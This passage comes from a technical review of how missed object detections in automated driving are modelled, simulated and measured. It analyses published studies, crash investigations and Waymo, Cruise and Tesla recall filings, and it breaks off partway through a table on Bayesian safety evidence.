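The permitted miss rate is about 300 times higher in the farthest band than in the nearest. This suits real sensors, which miss more objects at a distance. But the figures apply only to one-second misses, and longer ones, such as the 1.4-second run in the stopped-car study, would need stricter limits.

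Yu and colleagues also set limits on how far the system can misplace an object it detects. In their worst motorway case, a vehicle at 130 km/h follows one at 80 km/h, and the speed difference at impact stays below 50 km/h, which they treat as acceptable, if the position error is at most 17 metres. Oboril and colleagues classify anything above 30 km/h as a collision with severe or fatal injuries, so the 17-metre limit would allow crashes that count as failures in the MTBF model.

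Yu and colleagues then divide the limit for 25 to 50 metres between a camera detector and a lidar detector, whose results a tracker combines. They use Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a reward among players. A player's Shapley value is the average amount by which a group's reward rises when that player joins, taken over all the groups the player could join. Here the players are the accuracy, miss rate and false-alarm rate of each detector, and the reward is the tracker's miss rate.

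The researchers replaced some of the detectors' errors with correct results, in steps of 1%, and recorded how the tracker's output changed. They then fitted a formula that starts from the tracker's original miss rate of 4.8% and adds or subtracts an amount for each of the six measures. The lidar's miss rate had nearly eight times as much influence as the camera's. They calculated that, for the limit of 5.87 × 10⁻⁶, the camera detector could have a miss rate of up to 9.67% and the lidar detector up to 3.49%.

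The published numbers don't support these limits, which look very easy to meet. Putting all six component limits back into the formula gives a tracker miss rate of about 0.0011, nearly 200 times the limit. Rounding the starting value to 0.048 could by itself shift this result by 0.0005 in either direction, which is 85 times the limit. A straight-line fit to miss rates of a few per cent can't be accurate to a few parts in a million.

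Yu and colleagues' check has a similar problem. They ran the tracker 1,000 times on 5,793 frames with errors at the permitted level. In 65 runs it missed an object in one frame, and in another 12 it missed an object in two frames. They give the miss rate as 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ and conclude that it meets the requirement. But 89 missed frames out of 5.793 million is a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Both figures are also rates per frame, while the requirement is a rate per hour. At ten frames a second, 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per frame is about 0.55 missed frames an hour, more than 90,000 times the limit.

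The 5,793 frames also cover less than ten minutes of driving, which the tracker processed 1,000 times with different errors each time. That is too little driving to confirm a limit of one miss in 170,000 hours. The Shapley values are still useful for deciding which detector to improve first, because that requires only a ranking.

### When rain causes both the miss and the danger

The MTBF model multiplies an average miss rate by an average share of dangerous time. This is correct only if misses are no more common in dangerous situations than in safe ones. Oboril and colleagues make this assumption. Popov and colleagues say in both papers that hazardous environments may also be especially hard for the perception system, but their models use the same miss probability for every hazard within a driving state.

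For example, a hypothetical vehicle drives in rain 10% of the time. In rain, misses are more common, traffic bunches up and stopping takes longer.

| | Dry | Rain | Average over driving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe misses per million hours | 2 | 32 | 5 |
| Share of time in dangerous situations | 17% | 46% | 19.9% |
| Chance that a miss in such a situation ends in a collision | 25% | 50% | 27.5% |

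Multiplying the three averages gives 0.27 collisions per million hours. The correct method is to multiply within each column first and then weight the results by driving time:

0.9 × (2 × 0.17 × 0.25) + 0.1 × (32 × 0.46 × 0.50) = 0.81

The true rate is three times the one calculated from averages, and rain accounts for 91% of the collisions. Every average in the last column is correct, so more data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

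In the motorway model, this kind of error could make the calculated collision rate too low by a factor of at most about five, because danger is present 19.9% of the time. That limit would be reached if every severe miss occurred in a dangerous situation. The factor can be much larger for rarer dangers. If a pedestrian is in the vehicle's path for one second in every 10,000, and the detector's misses all occur in those seconds because most of these pedestrians are on unlit roads at night, the calculated rate could be too low by a factor of up to 10,000.

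Putze and colleagues propose a formula that avoids the error by making each probability depend on everything before it:

P(harm) ≤ sum over all combinations of P(trigger) × P(behaviour | trigger) × P(event | behaviour and trigger) × P(harm | event, behaviour and trigger)

If the trigger is rain, the last three factors must all describe driving in rain. If two triggers occur together, the sum may count some harm twice, which makes the estimate too high. Yu and colleagues add up their sources of risk in the same cautious way. But a cautious sum doesn't correct the error from multiplying factors that come from different conditions.

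The MTBF model can accommodate this, since Oboril and colleagues allow separate calculations for different types of driving, including day and night. But the data are hard to get. Drones are poorly suited to filming traffic in heavy rain or darkness, and a developer who splits 1.4 hours of perception data by weather may have no misses in some groups. Oboril and colleagues advise using fewer, broader groups when data are scarce. This makes each estimate steadier but hides the dependence, so a developer who follows the advice should use the worst plausible miss rate for the dangerous conditions.

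Dependence can also reduce risk. A system that detects rain, slows down and leaves more room, as Warg and colleagues suggest, will be in fewer dangerous situations just when it is most likely to miss something.

A miss can also create the danger. Suppose a vehicle at 120 km/h is 100 metres behind a lorry travelling at 80 km/h. This is not yet dangerous under the MTBF model's five-second rule, because the vehicle would need 5.9 seconds to reach the lorry even if it accelerated. If it overlooks the lorry for two seconds and keeps its speed, the gap shrinks to 78 metres and the time needed to reach the lorry falls to 4.9 seconds, which is dangerous under the rule. The model still counts the miss as harmless because it began in a safe situation. Traffic recorded from human drivers can't show how often this would happen, since those drivers had seen the lorry.

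## Simulation: injecting misses and counting collisions

Traffic models require the probability that an overlooked hazard ends in an accident, but Popov and colleagues had no data for it. Engineers can estimate this probability by hiding an object from a simulated vehicle, letting the vehicle drive on and counting how often it crashes. The result can replace the crash factor of 1 in the stopped-car study.

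A simulator can produce misses by rendering artificial camera images and lidar points and running the real detector on them. This takes a lot of computing, and the detector may perform differently on rendered images than on real ones. If it does, its misses in the simulator are weak evidence about its misses on the road. A perception error model replaces both the sensors and the detector. It takes the simulator's list of true object positions and deletes or moves some of the objects before the planner receives the list.

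### Fitting an error model

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, fitted such models to Apollo's perception software. They had introduced the idea in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, where they set the errors by hand. The newer method works as follows:

1. Replay the sensor recordings from nuScenes through Apollo, and store its object lists next to the human labels.
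2. Match each labelled object to a reported one, allowing up to ten metres between them.
3. Sort the labelled objects by position and visibility. The position grid has sectors of 30 degrees and rings ten metres deep, and there are four levels of visibility, from mostly hidden to almost fully visible.
4. For each combination, estimate how likely Apollo is to lose an object it has just detected, and how likely it is to find one it has just missed.
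5. For the detected objects, estimate the average and the spread of the errors in distance and direction.
6. Smooth the results, so that a grid cell with few objects borrows from its neighbours.

The two probabilities in the fourth step form a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. They determine how long misses last. If *a* is the probability of losing a detected object by the next step and *b* the probability of finding a missed one, then

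miss rate = a ÷ (a + b)

average run of misses = 1 ÷ b steps

Two invented detectors with the same miss rate show the difference this makes:

| | Scattered misses | Persistent misses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of losing a detected object (a) | 5% | 0.53% |
| Probability of finding a missed object (b) | 95% | 10% |
| Miss rate | 5% | 5% |
| Average run of misses | 1.05 frames | 10 frames |
| Share of runs that last 14 frames or more | about 10⁻¹⁷ | 25% |

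The fitted probabilities also depend on the length of a step. With two labels a second, they apply to steps of half a second, so using them unchanged in a simulation with ten steps a second would make every run of misses five times too short.

The model treats all objects in the same cell alike, so the simulation eventually detects even a car that the real detector never recognises. The model also can't produce false alarms, because it only alters objects that exist.

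More simulation doesn't improve the estimates of the miss rates. The nuScenes recordings contain 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds, or about 5.6 hours. A developer could simulate a million hours of driving with the fitted model and get a very precise crash rate, but that rate would still depend on the misses in those 5.6 hours.

Piazzoni and colleagues consider an error model valid only if the simulated vehicle behaves as it would with the real perception system. For a model fitted to real recordings, checking this properly requires physical tests. Checking that the simulated errors match the real ones in size and distribution is easier, but they think this is probably less effective.

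### How long a miss has to last

A team from the University of Waterloo and the supplier Denso, including one of the authors of the stopped-car study, analysed how the duration and size of an error affect a speed-control feature. In their example, a vehicle at 54 km/h brakes at 1 m/s² to stop five metres behind a stationary car. A run of misses interrupts the braking, and the vehicle accelerates at 1 m/s² until it detects the car again. It can then brake at up to 8 m/s². The team calculated the worst outcome for each total length of interruption, using the ISO 26262 severity classes:

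| Total interruption | Highest impact speed | Worst severity |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97–2.29 s | 19 km/h | S0 |
| 2.29–2.76 s | 28 km/h | S1 |
| 2.76–3.57 s | 37 km/h | S2 |
| Over 3.57 s | 54 km/h | S3 |

Lengthening the interruption by 1.6 seconds is enough to turn a light touch into a crash of the highest severity class. Timing also matters, because an interruption of 1.97 seconds causes contact only if it begins when the vehicle has slowed to about 2.5 m/s and is roughly eight metres from the car.

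Braking too weakly was much less dangerous than not braking, because the planner keeps recalculating how hard it has to brake. If the vehicle underestimated its own speed by about 29%, it would apply only half the required braking. Even if it did so throughout the approach, it would stop less than two metres beyond its target, still clear of the car.

The team then tested complete driving software in a detailed simulator. They hid the stopped car for a number of consecutive frames, starting at the most dangerous moment, and ran each case 100 times. None of the runs ended in a collision with 23 missed frames, 17% did with 24, and all did with 27. The team's calculation had guaranteed safety only up to 16 missed frames, mainly because it assumed that the vehicle would accelerate as hard as it could while the stopped car was hidden. The 500 runs took seven and a half hours on a desktop computer.

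If a crash in the stopped-car study took 24 misses instead of 14, the probability from its formula for an uncrowded scene would fall from 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. This again assumes independent misses, so it doesn't apply to cars that the detector never recognises.

### Six kinds of error at one intersection

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) compares misses with other perception errors. In the simulation, an automated vehicle has to cross a one-way street without traffic lights, where five other cars have the right of way and reach up to 54 km/h. The control software looks for a gap in the traffic and adjusts the vehicle's speed to use it. The driving simulator OpenDS runs the scene, and a MATLAB program alters the list of cars before the control software receives it.

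The study included 18,356 simulations, of which 8,695 were baseline runs without injected errors. The rest covered 200 combinations of settings, with about 50 runs each. The result for each type of error is an odds ratio, which is the odds of a collision with that error divided by the odds in the baseline runs. The published baseline odds are rounded to 0.01, but their standard error implies about 0.013, or collisions in about 1.3% of runs. The last column below uses that value.

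| Injected error | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection: one car disappears | 5.20 | 3.91–6.88 | about 6.3% |
| Blind region: all cars in a sector disappear | 4.92 | 3.69–6.54 | about 6.0% |
| Angular drift: positions are rotated | 2.52 | 1.94–3.27 | about 3.2% |
| Phantom: a non-existent car appears | 2.23 | 1.53–3.17 | about 2.8% |
| Latency: the list arrives late | 1.81 | 1.11–2.81 | about 2.3% |
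| Linear drift: distances are scaled | 1.46 | 0.68–2.74 | about 1.9% |

Misses and blind regions were the most dangerous errors, but the results depended heavily on the scene's layout. Hiding the first crossing car or inserting a phantom in its place raised the odds of a collision about sixfold, while the same errors with the third car lowered the odds to a quarter of the baseline. Rotating the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds sevenfold, but no rotation to the left had a significant effect. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no significant difference, and a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds.

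To study persistence, Nascimento and colleagues injected errors in two ways, with probabilities from 1% to 50%. For an intermittent error, the program drew a random number in every control cycle, about 69 times a second. For a permanent error, it drew once at the start, and the error either lasted the whole run or never occurred. On average, both methods affect the same share of cycles, so they differ only in how the errors are grouped. Permanent errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.86 and intermittent ones by 2.34.

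This comparison understates the effect of persistence. The five probabilities average 18%, so about 82% of the runs in the permanent group contained no injected error. If those runs had collisions at the baseline rate, about 20% of the runs with a permanent error must have ended in a collision. Nearly every run in the intermittent group contained errors, but only about 3% ended in a collision. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how many errors actually occurred.

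A tracker would probably widen the difference further. The tracker in the stopped-car study bridges gaps of up to 0.9 seconds, or about 62 of these control cycles. Even at a miss probability of 50%, an intermittent miss would almost never last that long. Nascimento and colleagues leave the effect of such filtering to later work.

Their other measure, the smallest distance to a crossing car, is harder to interpret. It averaged 8.62 metres in the baseline runs and 1.73 metres less in the permanent group. If only 18% of those runs contained an error, each error would have had to shorten the distance by about 9.5 metres, which is more than the baseline average. So something else must have differed between the baseline runs and the others.

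Runs with an error probability of 1% had no more collisions than the baseline, so switching on the injection software doesn't seem to have caused extra collisions by itself. It is still safer to compare only runs with the software on. Among these, the odds of a collision were about 13 times higher at an error probability of 50% than at 1%.

Nascimento and colleagues chose an intersection partly because intersections were the most common location in US reports of injury crashes involving moving vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance. They caution that these reports aren't adjusted for exposure, so the share of crashes at intersections doesn't show the risk per kilometre or hour of driving there. They also say their numerical results apply only to this one scene and control program.

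### Whether detection scores predict driving

Piazzoni and colleagues used their fitted models to compare three sets of sensors, each with Apollo's own perception and planning software. In one scenario a pedestrian steps into the road, in another the vehicle comes up behind a slower car, and the third combines the two. They ran each sensor set 500 times in each scenario and recorded how often the vehicle came within one metre of the pedestrian or the other car, which they consider as serious as a collision.

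| Sensors | Pedestrian | Slower car | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front camera only | 99.2% | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Lidar only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Camera, lidar and radar | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Detection rates would have ranked the setups differently. Straight ahead of the vehicle, the camera's detection rate fell more slowly with distance than the other two setups' rates. In the pedestrian scenario, the camera setup detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but its position estimates were so inaccurate that the planner didn't recognise the danger. The generous matching rule contributed to this mismatch, because it counted a pedestrian as detected even when the reported position was nine metres off.

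With the camera model, the same detection rates also led to both good and bad driving. The automated car kept a safe distance from the slower car in 38.4% of runs and came too close in the rest. It did better with both obstacles present than with the pedestrian alone, because the planner kept its speed lower.

These three sensor setups show that ranking systems by detection rate alone can put the most dangerous one first. A score that also penalised position errors might have ranked them correctly. However, three setups and one planner are too few to establish how well detection scores predict driving in general. Piazzoni and colleagues don't expect any single score to work for every planner, since one planner may handle false alarms well and wrong classifications badly, while another does the opposite.

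In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) calculate how dangerous each error is for a particular controller. Their risk function gives the expected future harm from making a given error in a given state, such as a position and speed. If they are unsure what errors the finished system will make, they average only the worst outcomes.

They first tried this on a pendulum that a controller has to keep upright using camera images. Suppose the pendulum leans to the right by 0.2 radians. If the perception system reports 0.4, the controller still pushes in the correct direction, but if it reports 0, the controller doesn't push at all. Both errors are the same size, so they count equally in a conventional accuracy score. Similarly, a vehicle's perception system could place a stopped car five metres too close, which leads to early braking, or five metres too far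 away, which may lead to a crash.

Adding the risk function to the training objective raised the pendulum's average time before failure from 234 steps to 492, out of a possible 500. In a simulated system that helps aircraft avoid one another, designing perception around risk reduced collision risk by up to 37%. Developers can also use the function to find the states in which a perception error would add the most risk, and collect more examples there. They would have to recalculate the function whenever they changed the controller.

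### Crashes too rare for ordinary simulation

The lidar setup had no near-collisions in 500 runs of each scenario. By the rule of three, this shows only that the probability of a near-collision is below about 0.6% per run. If only one run in a million ends in a crash, ordinary simulation needs ten billion runs to estimate that rate to within about 1%.

Importance sampling reduces the number. The tester simulates far more misses than the detector really makes, so that crashes become common, and then gives each crash a weight to correct for this:

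crash probability = (1 ÷ number of runs) × sum over crashes of (probability of that run at the real miss rate ÷ its probability at the raised miss rate)

In an invented example, a vehicle crashes if its detector misses an object in all three decisive frames. Each miss has an independent probability of 1%, so the true crash probability is one in a million. The tester raises the miss probability to 50%, and one run in eight then ends in a crash. To correct for the raised probability, the tester weights each crash by (0.01 ÷ 0.5)³, or 0.000008. Out of 1,000 runs, about 125 crash, so the estimated crash probability is 125 × 0.000008 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million. The typical error of this estimate is about 8%, and ordinary simulation would need about 140 million runs to match it.

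Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, applied the technique to automatic braking in CARLA. Two cars travel at 70 km/h, 15 metres apart, and the front car stops abruptly. The rear car brakes if its detector reports an obstacle within ten metres, and a gap of less than two metres counts as a crash. The error model is a small neural network trained on which of 37,498 objects in KITTI the camera detector YOLOv3 detected and which it missed. It predicts the probability of a detection from an object's type, position, rotation and occlusion.

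None of 10,000 ordinary runs crashed. Innes and Ramamoorthy then set the detection probability to 50% at all distances. Of 1,000 such runs, 748 crashed, and the weighted estimate of the crash probability was 4.75 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Their own method instead runs ten rounds of 100 simulations and, after each round, adjusts the miss probabilities to make the most dangerous runs more likely. It ended up with nearly normal detection at long range and many more misses when the cars were close. About half of the final 100 runs crashed, and the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

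The two estimates differ by a factor of about 10²⁹. The flat 50% setting produced many crashes, but nearly all of them included misses at harmless distances, which made them extremely unlikely under the real detector. A few runs with large weights then dominated the estimate. This problem was not visible in the number of crashes or in the standard error, which was less than half the estimate. The better estimate is also rough, with a standard error of about three-quarters of its value.

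Even if that estimate were precise, it would apply only to the error model, which treats misses in successive frames as independent given the object's type, position and other properties. If, for one car in 10,000, the real detector missed the car in every frame, the crash probability would be about 20 billion times higher than the estimate.

The recorded features seem to leave out much of what makes an object hard to detect. Given one detected object and one missed one, the model assigned the higher detection probability to the detected one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Innes and Ramamoorthy name weather, time of day and reflections from the road among the missing factors, and say their method relies on the model's probabilities being accurate.

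### A proof for cruise control

For simple driving tasks, mathematical analysis can replace some of the simulation. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a vehicle that follows another at a set distance. The model is again a Markov chain, in which misses begin and end at random with fixed average rates, and the measurements contain random noise. The controller sets the acceleration in proportion to the measured errors in distance and speed, and uses different settings during a miss.

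They prove that if the controller's settings satisfy certain matrix inequalities, the errors stay bounded on average:

expected value of (distance error² + speed error²) ≤ M in the long run

where M is a constant. Their method also finds settings that satisfy the inequalities, where it can. This rules out errors that keep growing, but not collisions. In their example, the vehicle should stay five metres behind the one in front, so it collides if the distance error reaches five metres. If M were 1, the proof would limit the probability of such an error at any given moment to 1 ÷ 5², or 4%. It wouldn't limit the probability of a collision at some point during a long drive.

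Yan and colleagues compared their controller with three others in 500 simulated runs each. When misses took up about 11% of the time, all four followed a vehicle moving at constant speed. When misses took up 43% of the time and the vehicle in front kept changing speed, only theirs remained stable, and some of the others collided within about seven seconds. But the misses in every test were short, averaging a quarter of a second. Only about one in 270 would have lasted the 1.4 seconds that can cause a crash in the stopped-car study.

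The proof assumes that the vehicle's motion follows linear equations and that the designer knows the rates at which misses begin and end. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that these rates may change with weather, traffic and light. The controller switches to different settings during a miss, so it has to detect that one is happening, and it still uses a noisy estimate of the other vehicle's relative speed. These assumptions are reasonable when the vehicle is already following a car and briefly stops detecting it, but they don't hold for a stopped car that the detector has never reported, because nothing would trigger the switch.

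## Road evidence: track tests, crashes, recalls and miles driven

Track tests and road records involve complete vehicles with real sensors and brakes, so they don't depend on a model of the detector's errors. But they usually show only the outcome, such as a collision, and investigators have to work out the cause afterwards. In several of the best-documented cases, the system had detected the object before the vehicle hit it.

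### Pedestrian braking at night

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, tests whether cars brake automatically for pedestrians. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a pedestrian crossing. The dummy wore white clothing, plain black clothing, or black clothing with either a reflective jacket or reflective strips on the limbs and joints. They tested each outfit with low beams at three levels of street lighting, and also tested the plain black clothing with high beams on an unlit road. They ran each combination up to three times, with the dummy crossing from either side.

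The cars hit the dummy in 59% of the 167 trials, but the three models performed very differently:

| | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 55 | 59 | 53 |
| Trials with a collision | 84% | 88% | 2% |
| Average speed reduction, all trials | 22% | 41% | 98% |
| Black clothing, unlit road, low beams | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black clothing, unlit road, high beams | 40% | 68% | 100% |
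| Reflective jacket, low beams | 0% | 53–62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips, low beams | 0% | 0% | 100% in all but one trial |

The collision rates aren't miss rates, because a car that detects the dummy too late also hits it. The averages imply that the Mazda lost about a third of its speed even in the trials that ended in a collision, so it must have detected the dummy in many of them. The Honda lost only about 7% of its speed in its collisions, which is more consistent with missing the dummy, though it could also have detected something without recognising it as a person. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have looked like separate segments instead of a whole person.

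The 84% figure can't be read as the probability that a Honda hits a pedestrian at night, because half of the outfits included reflective material, which few pedestrians wear, and testing in a given condition stopped early if the car repeatedly failed to respond or almost stopped in time. The results do show that neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the reflective strips under any lighting. Road workers and emergency crews wear similar strips, though usually on a fluorescent background that might work better.

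Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, reports that the Honda had earned "advanced", the second-highest grade, in the institute's own night-time ratings. The dummy in those tests wears a black shirt and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that a standard dummy may encourage manufacturers to design too narrowly for it, and they recommend varying its clothing.

Kidd and Spivey cite earlier research in which pedestrian braking systems reduced police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27%, but had no benefit on unlit roads at night. Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the US happen in the dark.

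### Tempe: detected, but never recognised as a pedestrian

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the software's behaviour and reported in 2019 that radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and lidar 5.2 seconds before. The vehicle was travelling at about 70 km/h and was then more than 100 metres away, so it could easily have stopped.

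The software classified the pedestrian in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the class changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving across the road. It identified the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid reacting to false alarms. The safety driver was not watching the road.

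The system detected her early enough, so the failures were in classification, tracking and the response. A test that counted any box around her as a detection would have scored the system highly, but one that also required the right class would have counted misses. A rate based on this crash would be almost meaningless even if the exact mileage were known, because the 95% confidence interval for a single observed event runs from 0.025 to 5.6 expected events.

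### Cruise: an estimate for children

In November 2023, The Intercept reported on internal safety documents from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Cruise staff were concerned that its vehicles might not take extra care around children. In one test, a vehicle detected a toddler-sized dummy but failed to keep enough distance and hit it with its side mirror.

Cruise replied that it had estimated the risk of a collision with a child at one in 300 million miles and had since reduced it. It also said that its vehicles had never hit a child on the road. By then, its vehicles had driven about five million miles without a driver. By the rule of three, five million miles without such a collision show only that the rate is below about one in 1.7 million miles. Confirming Cruise's estimate would take 900 million miles without one, so the estimate must have come mainly from simulation or modelling.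 The collision estimate also can't be converted into a miss rate for children without knowing how often a miss leads to a collision.

### Waymo: poles, gates and chains

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. Robotaxi recalls for these defects are usually software updates.

In May 2024, an empty Waymo vehicle in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole in an alley while pulling over at low speed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four conditions at once:

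1. The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driving surface.
2. The perception system gave it a low "damage score".
3. It was in the vehicle's intended path.
4. Nothing else nearby would have made the vehicle steer clear.

The second condition means the system had detected the pole but wrongly judged it harmless. A post on a safety blog, *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), adds that the map contained no error, although Waymo's remedy changed both the map and the software. Because all four conditions had to coincide, Waymo's vehicles had probably given other poles low scores without hitting them. Waymo doesn't report how many poles its vehicles encountered or scored, so nobody can calculate a rate from the filing.

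The second recall concerns collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA asked about seven collisions, and Waymo told it about nine more, making 16 between December 2022 and December 2024. Nobody was injured. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the system detected the object or how it responded, without saying which applied to which collision, so it is impossible to tell how many were misses. Some plausibly were, because a thin chain across a driveway gives lidar and cameras little to detect.

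Waymo's vehicles had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver by January 2025, according to company safety research cited in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, 2026). Dividing that mileage by the 16 collisions gives roughly one such collision every 3.5 million miles, though the mileage and the collisions may not cover exactly the same driving. The rate per gate or chain encountered is unknown.

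NHTSA's wider investigation of Waymo, which also covered collisions with parked vehicles, collected 367 reports. Of these, 109 involved crashes, including one with an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. NHTSA closed the investigation without further action.

Other Waymo failures happened after the vehicle had detected the object or hazard. In December 2023, a vehicle hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards after wrongly predicting how the truck would move, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*. In April 2026, an empty vehicle detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit but only slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

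Failures to recognise freeway closures in 2026 are closer to misses. On two days in April, six Waymo vehicles in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes for the May events. The system either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards. The rate of such failures can't be calculated from these 13 entries because the filing doesn't give the number of closures the fleet encountered.

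Waymo updated the software in June. In November it issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, one because some had entered closed freeway lanes and the other because some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California had barred the vehicles from its freeways days earlier (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The hand-signal recall may not involve a missed detection, because a vehicle can recognise a police officer and still misread the signal.

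In January 2026, a Waymo vehicle hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. A detector can't find a child who is completely hidden. NHTSA is investigating whether the vehicle was cautious enough for a school area at drop-off time.

### Tesla: driving in glare and fog

NHTSA is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. Tesla began dropping radar in 2021, and the system now relies on cameras alone. Separate software is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes, and in March 2026 upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which is normally the last stage before NHTSA seeks a recall. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to NHTSA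 (2026).

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. It also describes other crashes, found in Tesla's responses, in which the system didn't notice the poor visibility or warned the driver too late. In each of these other crashes, the system had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. They are the clearest missed detections among the road cases, although NHTSA doesn't say in how many the system never detected the vehicle. According to Tesla's analysis, an updated visibility monitor might have affected three of the nine listed crashes.

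Nobody outside Tesla can yet calculate a crash rate for driving in glare or fog. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Figures for the amount of driving in those conditions are also missing.

On 2 July, NHTSA asked Tesla for some of the data needed to calculate a rate. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) covers monthly mileage in each driving mode and the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Those answers were due on 12 August. Eight other answers, including details of each crash, were due by 23 September under NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). By early December, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

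The answers still wouldn't be enough to calculate the crash rate in poor visibility, because total mileage with FSD switched on doesn't show how much of the driving was in conditions such as fog. Suppose FSD drives a billion miles and has ten crashes in poor visibility, or one per 100 million miles. If only 1% of the driving was in poor visibility, the rate in those conditions is one per million miles.

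### What driving without a crash proves

To show with 95% confidence that severe crashes happen less than once in a million hours, test vehicles would have to drive three million hours without one, as in the motorway example, or about 4.7 million hours if one occurs. Ten vehicles that each drive 4,000 hours a year would take 75 years to reach three million hours.

Large fleets have made such totals realistic. Waymo's vehicles passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were then adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA. At an assumed average of 20 mph, that is 100,000 hours a week, so three million hours would take about 30 weeks. Showing a death rate below Germany's 2019 figure of one per 250 million kilometres would take 750 million kilometres without a death, or about four and a half years at the same pace.

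These calculations assume that the system and its driving conditions stay the same. Waymo releases new software several times a year, so its mileage total covers many versions. Those miles are full evidence of the current version's safety only if no update made it more dangerous.

Conservative Bayesian inference combines driving data with earlier evidence. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior for the crash rate, which engineers can rarely justify. They may be able to justify a single statement, such as 90% confidence, based on tests and safety analysis, that the rate is at most one crash in ten million hours. Of all the priors consistent with that statement, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the safety claim, so the result holds whichever of them is right.

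For driving without a crash, the worst prior puts the 90% at exactly one crash in ten million hours, the highest rate the statement allows. It puts the other 10% just above the target rate of one in a million, because an unsafe vehicle is most likely to complete the test without a crash if it only barely misses the target. The confidence that the vehicle meets the target is then

θ × e^(−εt) ÷ (θ × e^(−εt) + (1 − θ) × e^(−pt))

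where θ is the prior confidence, ε the low rate in the prior statement, p the target rate and t the number of hours driven. With θ = 0.9, ε = 10⁻⁷ and p = 10⁻⁶, after 830,000 hours the first term is 0.9 × 0.920 = 0.828 and the second is 0.1 × 0.436 = 0.044. The confidence is 0.828 ÷ 0.872, or 95%. Other values of the prior confidence give:

| Prior confidence in the low rate | Crash-free hours needed for 95% confidence |
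|---|---|
| 90% | 0.83 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 10% | 5.7 million |

Strong prior evidence therefore reduces the driving required by almost three-quarters compared with the rule of three, while weak prior evidence increases it. The shorter test is justified only if the 90% is. If that figure comes from a safety argument that assumes independent misses, but a few objects are undetectable, the test may well end before the vehicle meets one of them.

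Popov, a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, criticised the method in an April 2026 talk as too brittle once accidents occur. In the example above, the confidence is 99.3% after three million hours without a crash, but zero if one crash occurred in that time. This is because the prior allows the 90% probability to be placed at a rate of exactly zero, which a single crash rules out. Engineers can avoid this by adding a lower limit to the prior. If they assume that the rate is at least one crash in 100 million hours, the confidence after one crash is 64%.

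Popov's larger objection is that a single accident rate ignores where the vehicle drives. The alternative in the talk gives each set of operating conditions its own accident probability, and also estimates how often the vehicle is in each. One illustration has five sets of conditions and a small fleet that drives 500 miles without an accident. The accident probabilities are invented and far higher than on real roads. Applying Bayes' rule to Popov's inputs gives these averages:

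| Conditions | Share of miles, before | Share of miles, after | Accidents per 1,000 miles, before | Accidents per 1,000 miles, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 22.8% | 6.64 | 4.67 |
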